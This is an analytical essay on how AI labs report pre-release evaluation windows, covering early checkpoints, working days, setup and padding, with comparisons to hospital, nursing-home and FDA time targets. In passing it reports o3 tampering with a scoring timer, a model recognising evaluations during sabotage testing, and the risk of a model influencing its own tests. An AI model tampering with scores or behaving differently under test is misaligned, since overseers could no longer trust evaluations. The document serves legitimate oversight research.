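| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 9.8% | 64% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 85% | 0.6% | 5% |

If the released model succeeds at 93% of steps and the early checkpoint at 90%, ten attempts with the checkpoint will most likely all fail. The evaluator would report that the model couldn't complete the attack, although the released model could do it about once in ten tries. More testing time can partly make up for the checkpoint's weakness. With fifty attempts instead of ten, the evaluator would have an 83% chance of seeing the checkpoint succeed at least once, but only a 24% chance if it succeeded at 85% of steps. These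 figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and models can recover from mistakes.

Refusals can hide an ability too. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on a protein-design workflow, the model refused so many tasks that the remaining answers supported few conclusions. If the released version refuses less often, or users find ways around the refusals, they may be able to use an ability that the evaluator could barely measure.

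A dangerous result on an early checkpoint is therefore more informative than a harmless one. If the checkpoint can help with an attack, the lab has a warning, even though later training might alter that ability. If the checkpoint can't help, the released model may still be able to. A long window usually serves to reassure the public that testers had plenty of time and found nothing alarming, but finding nothing alarming in a weaker version is poor evidence that the released model is safe.

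### Four releases

The table shows what labs and evaluators have published about outside testing of four models. The dates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from miclchen's timeline, and the rest from OpenAI's system cards.

| Model | Evaluator | Access | Version tested | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days, dates not given | an earlier checkpoint | 27 February 2025 |
| GPT-5 | METR | first checkpoint 10 July, preliminary results 1 August | a first checkpoint; later versions not specified | 7 August 2025 |
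| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | checkpoints on 24 and 26 January, end date not given | two checkpoints | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | two pre-release checkpoints | 23 April 2026 |

OpenAI describes METR's work on GPT-4.5 as quick experiments and says METR's findings were more robust because it also received some of the company's internal results. OpenAI ran automated tests during training and on early checkpoints, then a final set on the launched model. In this account, only OpenAI checked the final version, and the seven days of outside testing apply to an older one. A week is too short to look inflated, but if OpenAI had handed over the same checkpoint three weeks earlier, it could have reported a month.

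GPT-5 had the longest documented window among the recent models in miclchen's timeline, at 28 days from first checkpoint to release. METR says its evaluation took three weeks. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI chose the bracket of two to three weeks. That was roughly right if METR's access ended when it delivered its results, but OpenAI could have chosen a higher bracket if access continued until launch. Neither case suggests that OpenAI was looking for the highest number.

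OpenAI also told the Institute that GPT-5's outside assessors had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, but it did not give the number of days for each. OpenAI lists SecureBio's scores for two versions, one labelled 13 July and another, trained to be helpful-only, labelled 26 July. If the labels are the dates on which OpenAI produced those versions, they were 25 and 12 days old at launch. On a test about human pathogens, the 13 July version scored 53.7% and the helpful-only version 42.9%. The two differ in safety training as well as date, so the gap doesn't measure how much GPT-5 changed between those dates, but it does show that a score for "GPT-5" can differ by more than ten points depending on the version.

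METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that increased access and better evaluation methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. We can't tell from her comment how much the extra time helped and how much the deeper access did, but in this case a longer window did coincide with better testing.

The window for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 days if counted from the first checkpoint Apollo Research received. That checkpoint arrived on a Saturday and the second on the following Monday, so counting from the first adds two days but no ordinary working day. The 12-day figure alone would mislead readers about both evaluations. Apollo has indicated that its testing took less than 12 days, and it gave no formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. AISI had three working days with the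 model.

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, ending two weeks before release. Counted from first access to launch, the window would be 21 days. SecureBio received two checkpoints and ran its benchmarks on the later one, but it did not publish the date it received that checkpoint. Three experts also spent about 22 hours questioning both. The results in SecureBio's report are for these pre-release checkpoints, which OpenAI acknowledges "differ slightly from the deployed model." OpenAI says SecureBio plans to repeat its evaluations on the deployed version.

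Other evaluators of GPT-5.5 had versions closer to the final one. AISI and CAISI tested what OpenAI calls a representative launch checkpoint, and Apollo Research tested a representative checkpoint of the final model. When evaluators test different versions, a single number of days can't describe the testing time for a release.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, but the report contains no access dates, so readers can't tell how long METR had it. Even with the final checkpoint, METR didn't get a firm result. It estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if attempts to cheat counted as failures, and tasks of more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

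None of these timelines shows why a lab shared a version when it did. The labs may have shared what they had as soon as it was useful.

### The case for early access

An evaluator can do a lot of necessary work on a version that will never be released. It can connect its test software to the lab's systems, find the tasks that fail because of a formatting error, and learn how the model tends to refuse. SecureBio noticed, for example, that GPT-5.5 sometimes made simple indentation errors when submitting code. An evaluator that knows about such errors early can decide how to handle them before the release candidate arrives. A team whose tests already work can do far more in four days with the release candidate, even if it throws away every score from the early checkpoint.

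Early findings also give the lab time to respond. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review that took several weeks before the release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outside assessors to criticise this method and changed the procedure in response to their comments. The assessors did not independently test the model, but comments that arrived the day before launch could hardly have led to the same changes.

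Some safety questions also require evidence from a model's development. In its account of METR's work on GPT-4.5, OpenAI notes that outsiders can give only limited assurances from capability tests on a fully trained model, and that tests during development may be important for stronger assurances. For instance, an evaluator that sees several checkpoints can notice that a model has started to hide its mistakes or that an ability is growing quickly.

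Charnock and colleagues warn, however, that a longer window leaves more time for the model to change. A lab can prevent this by finishing the model before the window starts, but then it has to delay the release by four weeks. If a rule requires 20 days and doesn't specify the version, the easiest way for labs to comply will be to start with an early checkpoint. Requiring 20 days with the release candidate would delay every launch by about a month, including minor updates. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, states that at least 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems", which suggests keeping the long delay for models that differ a lot from their predecessors.

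### What 28 days can contain

Suppose a lab gives an evaluator an early checkpoint on a Monday and launches the model four weeks later. The lab reports a 28-day window, which contains 20 business days. The evaluator spends the first 16 business days on the early checkpoint and the last 4 on the release candidate. The total happens to match GPT-5's window, but the split is invented.

By the strict definition of effective testing time, the evaluator had four days, unless the checkpoint was already equivalent to the released model. That is harsh if the two versions are similar. A fairer estimate gives the early days partial credit, according to how many of the early results still hold for the release candidate. If that share is c, the informative time in business days is

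4 + 16c

The informative time is 4 days if none of the early results hold, 12 if half of them do, and 20 if all of them do. Each additional 10% of the early results that holds adds 1.6 days. The lab reports 28 calendar days in every case.

The share of results that still hold can differ between kinds of test within one window. Suppose 90% of the biology results still hold, but only 15% of the jailbreak results do because the lab has rebuilt its safeguards. The same window then contains 18.4 informative days for biology and 6.4 for safeguards. A lab that makes its final changes only to the safeguards can truthfully say that the model hardly changed, even though most of the evaluator's work on jailbreaks is out of date.

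The formula leaves out the value of preparation, so it somewhat undervalues early access. It also weights every result equally, although one new ability to plan a cyberattack may matter more than fifty unchanged answers about cell biology.

### Measuring the carry-over

An evaluator can estimate c by running some of its tests twice. Before the release candidate arrives, it picks a fixed set of tasks and keeps the choice secret so that the lab can't prepare the model for them. It runs the tasks on the early checkpoint and later on the release candidate, with the same prompts, tools and token limits. Otherwise, it couldn't tell a change in the model from a change in the test. If the lab has added a higher effort setting in the meantime, the evaluator needs to run the tasks separately at that setting.

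In an invented example with 100 tasks, the early checkpoint solves 40 and the release candidate 43. Both versions solve 38 tasks, the early checkpoint alone solves two, the release candidate alone solves five, and neither solves the other 55. The two versions get the same result on 93 tasks, so c is 0.93 and the window contains about 18.9 informative days.

A few of the seven changes may be due to chance, since models often give different answers to the same question. The evaluator can check by running the set twice on the early checkpoint. If only 95 of the 100 results match, then 93 is close to the best that any two versions could achieve. A set full of questions that are very easy or impossible for both versions will also give a high c, even if the model has changed a great deal. The set should include plenty of tasks that the early checkpoint narrowly failed, since new abilities will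 probably show up there first.

The evaluator also needs to know how large an improvement it might have missed. The release candidate solved three more tasks than the checkpoint. By the usual approximation for paired results, the standard error is

√(2 + 5 − (5 − 2)²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points, so the true gain plausibly lies between a loss of about 2 points and a gain of about 8. If the evaluator decided beforehand that a gain of less than 10 points wouldn't alter its conclusions, it can keep its early results. If its limit was 5 points, it needs more tasks. Had it used a different set of 100 tasks for each version, the standard error would have been about 7 points, too large to settle either question. It should still read the five newly solved tasks one by one, because a small average gain can include a dangerous ability.

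Four days are probably enough for such a check when the tests are automated. Questioning by experts is harder to repeat but still feasible. SecureBio's 22 hours, split among three people, come to about one working day each. Labs already do some of this internally, as OpenAI did with its final round of automated tests on GPT-4.5. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic tried to reproduce them on both the earlier versions and the final one. AISI first got access to an early version of that model only seven days before launch, so even a short window can include such a check.

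An evaluator could make the comparison instead of the lab, but it would need proof that the last version it received was the one released, and permission to publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has made public treat the outputs of unreleased models, including individual checkpoints, as confidential and require assessors to submit any publication for approval. After launch, an evaluator can usually test the public model and publish the score, but the early score needed to show how much the model had changed stays confidential unless the lab agrees to release it.

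## How can days without testing be counted?

An evaluator can have the right version of a model and still test it on only some of the days in the window. In November 2025, CAISI had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 that included at least two or three days of red-teaming, according to a system-card passage that miclchen quotes. A weekend, setup and analysis could easily account for the rest. Labs seldom publish both the length of the window and the number of days spent testing. For the next model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports only that CAISI had a one-week window.

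### Calendar days and working days

Four weeks contain eight weekend days. Automated tests can run through a weekend if someone starts them on Friday and nothing breaks, but expert questioning and debugging usually stop. Holidays reduce the number of working days further. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026, began on the Thursday before Easter. They included six weekdays, or four for anyone who took Good Friday and Easter Monday off.

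AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6 over three working days. This figure is more useful than most because it counts days of testing and excludes weekends, but it is easy to misread beside the figure for the previous model, Opus 4.5. AISI began testing Opus 4.5 on Thursday 13 November 2025, and the testing lasted eight days. Eight working days would have run into launch day, 24 November, so these were probably calendar days, six of them weekdays. If so, testing fell from six working days to three, rather than from eight to three. If the three working days for Opus 4.6 spanned a weekend, a lab could truthfully have reported them as five days.

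AISI used those three days to test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside a lab. It found no sabotage, but it tried only a limited number of scenarios, and the model was good at recognising tests. When AISI asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, the model chose correctly 80% of the time.

OpenAI and METR give different lengths for METR's work on o3. OpenAI reports 15 days in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, while METR wrote "only three weeks", in a sentence that miclchen quotes. Both are right if OpenAI counted working days, since three weeks contain fifteen. If OpenAI counted calendar days, they included about eleven working days, and METR's three weeks presumably also included some preparation or writing-up. OpenAI gives no start or end date that would settle which it counted. The 15 days also covered both o3 and o4-mini, so a table listing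 "15 days" beside each model would suggest twice as much testing time as METR had.

### Before the first test

Finding testers takes time too. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch. The Financial Times reported that GPT-4's testers had six months. Only testers who started before about mid-September, within weeks of the first approaches, could have had that long. Later testing periods look hurried next to those six months, but the figure may describe the whole programme better than a typical tester's access.

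If a lab starts counting when it signs the contract or issues the first password, its total includes the days before the evaluator's first successful query. After agreeing to work together, the lab and the evaluator still have to settle confidentiality, open accounts and connect the evaluator's software to the model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes what this involved for a government body in 2024. AISI limited access to named lists of staff and used code names for each company and each testing exercise. It also wanted a helpful-only version of the model, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and protections such as a guarantee that the company wouldn't log its tests. Someone at the lab has to approve or build most of these things.

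An evaluator that has worked with the lab before may finish all this in an afternoon, but a new one could need a week or more. The same reported window can therefore include less testing when the evaluator is new.

### Outages, limits and waiting

The connection to a model can also fail once testing has started. METR had this problem when it evaluated several DeepSeek and Qwen models that were already public. The unreliable connection made it hard to give Qwen2.5-72B more than 2 million tokens per run, a quarter of what METR allowed DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5-72B was also the only model in the group that METR thought might do substantially better with a larger budget, so the connection may have lowered its score. In a test before release, the same fault would also use up testing days.

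A usage limit can lengthen a testing period without any fault. AISI's ten attempts at a simulated network attack with GPT-5.5 could use up to a total of a billion tokens. Suppose a lab lets an evaluator process a million tokens a minute. If the attempts use the full billion and nothing else slows the work down, they take about 17 hours. At a tenth of that rate, they take about a week, though the evaluator learns no more from them.

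Evaluators sometimes have to wait for the lab as well. In the earlier example of a 30-day window, the total included the working week between the lab withdrawing its checkpoint and the release candidate arriving. A team can use a gap like that to read earlier results if it hasn't already read them all.

### Useful days when no test is running

Some days without a running test contribute as much as the tests do. Before AISI connects a model, it designs and reviews its evaluations and even drafts the report of results. This preparation is probably part of why it could do useful work on Opus 4.6 in three working days. It compared the model with two earlier ones on the same measures, so it presumably had most of the tests ready. A team that had to write its tests first would have needed much longer.

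Other preparation has to wait for the model. AISI can decide in advance how it will look for the best prompts and tools, but it can only choose them after it gets access. METR spent roughly one workday per model on this kind of elicitation for the DeepSeek and Qwen models, less than for some earlier models.

Test software also needs repairs. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results. It warned that a misaligned model could influence its own tests this way, though it didn't consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. Extra days for debugging might have produced no new scores, but they would have given staff time to check more of the code themselves.

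Analysis can change a result completely. In one task, METR asked o3 to speed up a computation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, the model successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer so the program appeared to take almost no time. METR scores such runs as zero when it estimates what a model can do. An evaluator without time to examine how the model got its scores could have reported the tampering as skill.

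Then someone has to write up the findings. AISI's quickest automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. So a two-week window can be well spent even if tests run for only four days. The lab usually contributes to the text too. Apollo Research co-wrote the summary of its work in the Opus 4.6 system card, and OpenAI printed its own summary of METR's report on o3. Agreeing on wording adds no evidence, but the lab needs some time before launch to act on the findings. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release, and those days could have been valuable even if METR ran no more tests.

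The table sorts the days by what they contribute and whether the evaluator needs the model for them.

| Day spent on | Contribution to the evaluation | Needs the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting, contracts, accounts | necessary, but produces no evidence | only to check that the connection works |
| Designing tests | decides what the tests can show | mostly no |
| Finding the best prompts and tools | makes a failed test more informative | yes |
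| Debugging | prevents false results | usually |
| Reading results | shows what the scores mean | only for follow-up tests |
| Writing and agreeing the report | lets the lab act, if there is time left | no |
| Outage, or waiting for a version | none, unless the team has other work | – |

Work that doesn't need the model lengthens the window only if it happens after access begins. Effective testing time excludes some useful work, so a low figure doesn't prove that anyone wasted time.

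### Several evaluators, and days after the launch

A lab with several evaluators has to reduce their access periods to one figure. The AI Safety Index asks for the longest, which tends to rise with the number of evaluators even if none of them gets more time. Suppose each evaluator's access is equally likely to last any length between 0 and 20 days. The longest period then averages 10 days with one evaluator, 16 with four and 18 with nine, although each evaluator still gets 10 on average.

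The evaluator with the longest period may also have learned the least. If Apollo Research had access to Opus 4.6 from its first checkpoint until launch, its period was longer than AISI's or CAISI's. But Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic published Apollo's advice that the testing shouldn't count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

A testing period can also include time after the launch. GPT-4o's red-teaming ran for sixteen or seventeen weeks, from early March to late June 2024, but only about ten of those weeks came before the launch on 13 May. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), red-teaming of the version for software developers was still going on when the company published the card on 8 August, so a count from the first day of testing to the last would already have exceeded five months.

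More than 100 outside testers took part, in four phases. Ten worked on early checkpoints in the first phase, and the third and fourth phases had 65 each. Testers in the last phase used the final candidates through a phone app, as customers would. OpenAI gives no dates for the phases, so it isn't clear how many of these people had started before 13 May.

The late weeks weren't necessarily padding, however. OpenAI had asked the testers to concentrate on the risks of speech, and in August it was still offering the new voice mode only in a limited trial. The June testing came too late for people who typed to GPT-4o in May, but it was done before release for those who first spoke to it in August. OpenAI could have avoided the confusion by reporting separate testing windows for text and voice.

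### From 28 days to four

In the earlier example, the 28-day window had 20 business days. The evaluator spent the first 16 on an early checkpoint and the other 4 on the release candidate. Suppose the evaluator spent three of those first 16 days on contracts and accounts, lost two to an outage, and spent one waiting for a newer version.

| What someone counts | Days |
|---|---|
| Calendar days from first access to launch | 28 |
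| Business days | 20 |
| Business days without the 3 of set-up, 2 of outage and 1 of waiting | 14 |
| Days of work on the release candidate | 4 |

As before, the early work deserves partial credit, according to the share c of early results that still hold for the release candidate. With six early days gone, the informative time falls from 4 + 16c to

4 + 10c

The lost days reduce the evaluator's informative days from 12 to 9 if half the early results still hold, and from 18.4 to 13 if 90% do. The loss is larger when the early checkpoint is close to the final model, because the missed testing would have been more informative.

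The timing of a fault matters too. If the two-day outage had come in the last week, the evaluator would still have had 14 days of work, but only two of them with the release candidate. It might not have had time to repeat its early tests and find out how large c was.

Subtracting all six days may be too harsh. If the team used the outage to read results it needed to read anyway, it lost less than two days. The three days of set-up were the easiest to avoid. If the lab and the evaluator had finished the contract and the accounts before access began, the same 28 days would have contained 17 days of work.

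## What happened when other fields rewarded time or hours?

Nobody has yet tied a large reward to the number of days an AI lab allows for testing. But governments have tied money, jobs and public ratings to measures of time in other fields, and researchers have studied the results in English hospitals, in American nursing homes and at the US drug regulator.

The hospital and drug targets limit how long something may take, whereas a lab would want to report a longer time. The methods of gaming are still similar. People change when the clock starts or stops, or neglect work that nobody measures.

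### Four hours in an English emergency department

From 2001 the British government published a yearly star rating for each trust, a public body that runs hospitals or other health services in England. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the ratings as "targets and terror". The ratings drew on about 50 kinds of target, including a few key ones. A trust that did badly was publicly shamed, and its managers risked losing their jobs.

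One target was for patients to spend no more than four hours in an accident and emergency department. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using the departments.

In 2004/05, 96% of stays were under four hours according to official figures, but only 77% of patients surveyed said theirs was. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that visits really did get shorter. The remaining gap of 19 points is too large to ignore, but it doesn't measure gaming, because people misremember how long they waited and some hospitals timed patients with computer systems more than ten years old.

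Some hospitals met the target by speeding up care only while the government was measuring their performance. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that many had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations for that period. Patients who came during those weeks did get quicker care, but the figures were a poor guide to the rest of the year.

Other hospitals delayed the start of the clock by keeping patients in ambulances outside the department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. The clock started only when a patient entered the department, so no one had to falsify a record. But those ambulances couldn't answer other calls, and Bevan and Hood cite a case in which a patient died. A second target gave hospitals 12 hours to get an emergency patient into a hospital bed. Some responded by moving patients on trolleys into hallways and counting the trolleys as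 beds.

Like the hospital, a lab that counts testing time from the first checkpoint it shares is choosing a convenient start, though it moves the start earlier rather than later. The hospital did more direct harm, because sick people waited outside.

For *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments*, Locker and Mason asked England's major departments for data on every new patient in April 2004. Bevan and Hood report that departures peaked at the four-hour mark. The peak is hard to interpret on its own, because a doctor who hurries to see a patient after three hours and fifty minutes adds to it, as does a clerk who changes a recorded time of 4:05 to 3:55.

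### Eight minutes for an ambulance

From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Missing it had no consequences at first, and in 1999–2000 some trusts still managed only 40%. In 2002–03 the government made it a key target in the star ratings, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reported nearly 70%. Similarly, there may be no known gaming of long testing windows because the rewards for them are modest.

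Bevan and Hood mention that it was unclear when the eight minutes began. An ambulance service might start the clock when the phone rings, or when the operator knows where the patient is and what is wrong. If the two are a minute apart, the choice changes the measured response time by an eighth of the target.

Trusts also differed in which calls they counted. Some logged fewer than 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening, and others more than 50%. Differences in local health can hardly explain a gap that large. A trust that puts few calls in the category can concentrate its ambulances on them. Bevan and Hood describe urgent patients who waited behind less serious cases because of how the rules classified calls.

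Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Normally, the number of responses falls unevenly but gradually from one minute to the next. In these trusts, it jumped at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, as if someone had lowered the recorded times of responses that took between eight and nine minutes. This spike was much more pronounced than the peak in the emergency departments.

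The better trusts didn't go far beyond 75%. There were also strong allegations that some trusts had moved depots from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people quickly. Their response times would then be genuine, but people in rural areas would wait longer. Bevan and Hood describe a general tendency for performance to crowd towards a target from both sides, because nobody gains from exceeding it. Minimum testing periods could have the same effect. In the earlier calculation, a lab that would have tested for 25 days carried on doing so under a 20-day rule, but in practice its managers might push to cut the extra five days.

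### Work outside the target

Waiting lists for planned treatment show both the strongest sign of real improvement and the worst harm. According to official figures, by March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland didn't use star ratings, and there the share of people on waiting lists who had waited that long was 10%, 16% and 22% respectively. These countries give some idea of what might have happened in England without the ratings, which a before-and-after comparison can't do. The comparison is inexact because, after devolution, their health policies also differed from England's in other ways.

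The English figures still came from the trusts that the government was rating. Auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 and found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. An earlier inquiry found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the staff involved were junior employees following an incorrect procedure.

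At one large hospital, the eye department met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number is probably higher. This is an example of the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which rewarding a measured task draws effort away from unmeasured ones.

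Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. They suggest this is because a government that has promised shorter waits also benefits from good figures, so it has little incentive to look for gaming.

### Did patients benefit?

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) examines how the four-hour limit affected patients' health, using records of 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the government required hospitals to deal with 95% of patients within four hours. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed this target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average emergency patient.

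The records show an obvious peak in departures just before the limit, with more than 10% of patients leaving in the last ten minutes, according to a VoxEU column on the research. To estimate the target's effect, Gruber and colleagues needed to know how long patients would have stayed without it, but no systematic data existed from before the target.

Gruber and colleagues estimated how many patients would have left at each point if four hours had no special importance. They sorted visits into ten-minute groups, fitted a smooth curve to the groups below 180 minutes and above 400, and extended the curve through the range in between. The number of extra patients leaving just before four hours should equal the number missing just after it, and the researchers chose 400 minutes as the upper end because the two numbers then matched.

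By this estimate, the target shortened visits by an average of 21 minutes, or 8%, for patients in the affected range, and by 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours.

Working out the effect on treatment takes another step. The patients who would have stayed past four hours tend to be sicker. Once they leave earlier, the group leaving before four hours contains more people who need a hospital bed, even if doctors treat everyone as before. Gruber and colleagues therefore divide the observed rate of admission, or of death, into three parts:

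observed rate = rate without the target + composition effect + distortion effect

The composition effect comes from patients changing groups, and the distortion effect comes from doctors treating the same patients differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if there were no target, hospitals would admit 35% of patients who leave in the fourth hour and 45% of those who leave later. The target moves some of the later patients into the fourth-hour group, where they make up a quarter of the total. If doctors treated everyone as before, that group's admission rate would be 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 45 = 37.5%. If the records show 42%, the remaining 4.5 points are the distortion effect.

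Admission stopped the four-hour clock, so a hospital could meet the target by moving a patient to a ward. Admissions rose by 4.6 percentage points, about 12% above the level expected after adjusting for the mix of patients. Gruber and colleagues conclude that the additional admissions were largely placeholders, because they brought no significant increase in procedures or length of stay. The government paid for these admissions, and its payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%.

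Even so, deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. The effect shrank to about 3% after a year. Gruber and colleagues estimate that 17,800 more people survived at least 30 days in 2012/13 because of the target.

Either faster care or the extra admissions could have saved these people, but two comparisons suggest it was faster care. Patients with the most serious diagnoses had the largest cuts in waiting time and the largest falls in deaths, but their admissions rose no more than other patients'. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, yet the effect on deaths was about the same. The largest falls in deaths were among patients with conditions such as blood infections and strokes, for which fast treatment matters most.

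Gruber and colleagues also checked whether staff were altering the times. If staff record waiting times honestly, the times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often. Using this test, they found that staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1% of records. They also note that 23% of hospitals missed the target in 2011/12 by less than two percentage points. If those hospitals could easily have altered a few records, they would presumably have done so to avoid the fines.

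The estimates depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The most important is that the target didn't affect patients who left within three hours. If doctors had neglected those patients to attend to people near the limit, the method would have missed the harm. Gruber and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared busy and quiet periods. The method also assumes that patients who left earlier because of the target were like those who stayed past four hours anyway. The patients who left earlier had slightly worse medical histories, which would tend to make the estimated benefit too small. Gruber and colleagues kept the 14% estimate in the version they published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2023, but it comes from one country and one method.

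Their result is compatible with the gaming that Bevan and Hood describe, because the two studies cover different years and a target can save lives even while hospitals make pointless admissions to meet it. The invented Lab A likewise added four days of real testing along with ten days of padding.

AI testing might not go as well, however. A patient with a blood infection benefits from spending an hour less in the emergency department, whatever the hospital's motive, but an extra day in a testing window helps only if someone uses it. Hospitals had to do some of what the government wanted in order to improve their figure, while a lab may be able to improve its figure without doing any more testing.

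### Nursing hours before and after payroll records

The hours measured in nursing homes are more like AI testing time, because they are work put in rather than a delay that everyone wants to shorten. The US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for public health insurance, publishes ratings of nursing homes and uses staffing as one sign of quality.

Until 2017, nursing homes reported their own staffing for the two weeks before their annual inspection. Inspections came within a known period, so homes could often bring in extra staff beforehand, according to RTI International's *Nursing Home Staffing*. Under a new system required by the Affordable Care Act, homes began to submit staffing hours for every day of the year, taken from payroll and other records that an auditor can check.

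*Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) examined a year of payroll data from 15,399 nursing homes. Of these, 70% had reported more staffing under the old system than their payroll records showed, according to McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*. The difference was largest at for-profit homes and smallest at government-run ones. McKnight's reported that a separate Kaiser Health News analysis also found lower staffing at seven in ten homes, with an average fall of 12%.

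A home could produce a gap of that size without inventing any hours. Suppose it normally provides 3.5 hours of care per resident per day and raises this to 4 hours for the two weeks before its inspection. It truthfully reports 4 hours, but payroll records for the whole year show an average of 3.52, which is 12% lower. The home has raised its reported staffing by 14% but its staffing over the year by only about half a percent.

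Some homes may instead have exaggerated their hours or made mistakes, and the two systems may have counted some staff differently. We therefore can't work out from the 12% how much homes were gaming the old figure, but it does show how unreliable that figure was for a family choosing a home.

The AI Safety Index's question about the longest access has the same weakness, since a lab can give a high answer by granting long access just once. A record of every evaluator's access to every release would be harder to inflate this way.

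Daily records also showed weekend drops in staffing that an average hides. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that about 15,650 homes provided an average of 3.85 hours of care per resident per day. At weekends, total staffing was about 17% lower, and staffing by registered nurses, the most highly trained group, was 38% lower.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's press release *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) gives weekend figures from Geng and Stevenson's study: 17 minutes for registered nurses, nine for licensed practical nurses and 12 for nurse aides. These are almost certainly reductions in the care a resident receives at weekends, although the press release presents them as totals. They add up to 38 minutes, and a 17% cut from 3.85 hours is 39 minutes.

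According to Vanderbilt Health, more than half of the nursing homes met CMS's expected total staffing level for their residents less than 20% of the time. A home's yearly average could look acceptable even if its residents often got too little care on Sundays. A total of testing days can hide similar unevenness.

Payroll records make it harder for a nursing home to report hours that nobody worked, since it would have to pay the wages or falsify its accounts. But they don't show how well staff use their hours or know the residents. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* (2026) describes a growing short-term workforce that the official turnover measures miss, even though homes have submitted payroll data since 2017. A home may have the right number of nurses on duty every day, but different ones each week. An AI lab could likewise report accurate hours from evaluators who were new to its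 systems and spent much of their time learning to use them.

It is also uncertain whether the change improved care. Williams and colleagues found that homes with more staff had better inspection and quality ratings, so the hours do seem to be related to quality, but this doesn't show that residents became safer after 2017. Geng and Stevenson studied only one year, so their study can't show whether homes hired more nurses once payroll figures became public.

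### Drugs approved close to the deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a deadline for reviewing each new drug. No law forces it to meet the deadline, but Congress considers its record of doing so when deciding whether to renew the agency's power to charge drug companies fees. Those fees paid for about half of the FDA's spending on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*.

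KFF Health News describes a 2008 study, led by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, of 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 drugs approved within two months of their review deadline, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the other 216. The study also found that drugs approved near the deadline were more than four times as likely to leave the market for safety reasons or to need a prominent new warning.

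If reviewers hurry as a deadline approaches, they may miss problems they would have caught with another month. A fixed launch date could put evaluators of an AI model in the same position. But the deadline group could have more problems even if reviewers never hurried, because a drug with a worrying side effect takes longer to review and so is more likely to reach the deadline.

The FDA rejected the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency couldn't reproduce them and was preparing a detailed letter to the journal. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter's group had put fewer than a third in that period, so the two sides were apparently sorting the drugs differently.

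So few drugs had severe problems that moving a few between groups would change the result substantially. The percentages correspond to about 14 such drugs in the deadline group and seven in the other. If four of the 14 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11% and 5%, and the deadline drugs would be about twice as likely to have problems, instead of more than four times as likely. This is only an illustration, since the FDA's corrections could have widened or narrowed the gap.

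Carpenter and other colleagues published a follow-up in 2012, which also drew criticism. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the follow-up contained several clear data errors and left out obvious factors that could affect both when a drug is approved and how safe it is. The case therefore gives a plausible reason to worry about hurried reviews, but not a reliable estimate of the harm.

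### What limited gaming, and what improved

The table leaves out the drug deadlines because the dispute over the data makes them hard to classify.

| Measure | Ways to improve the figure alone | What limited them | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
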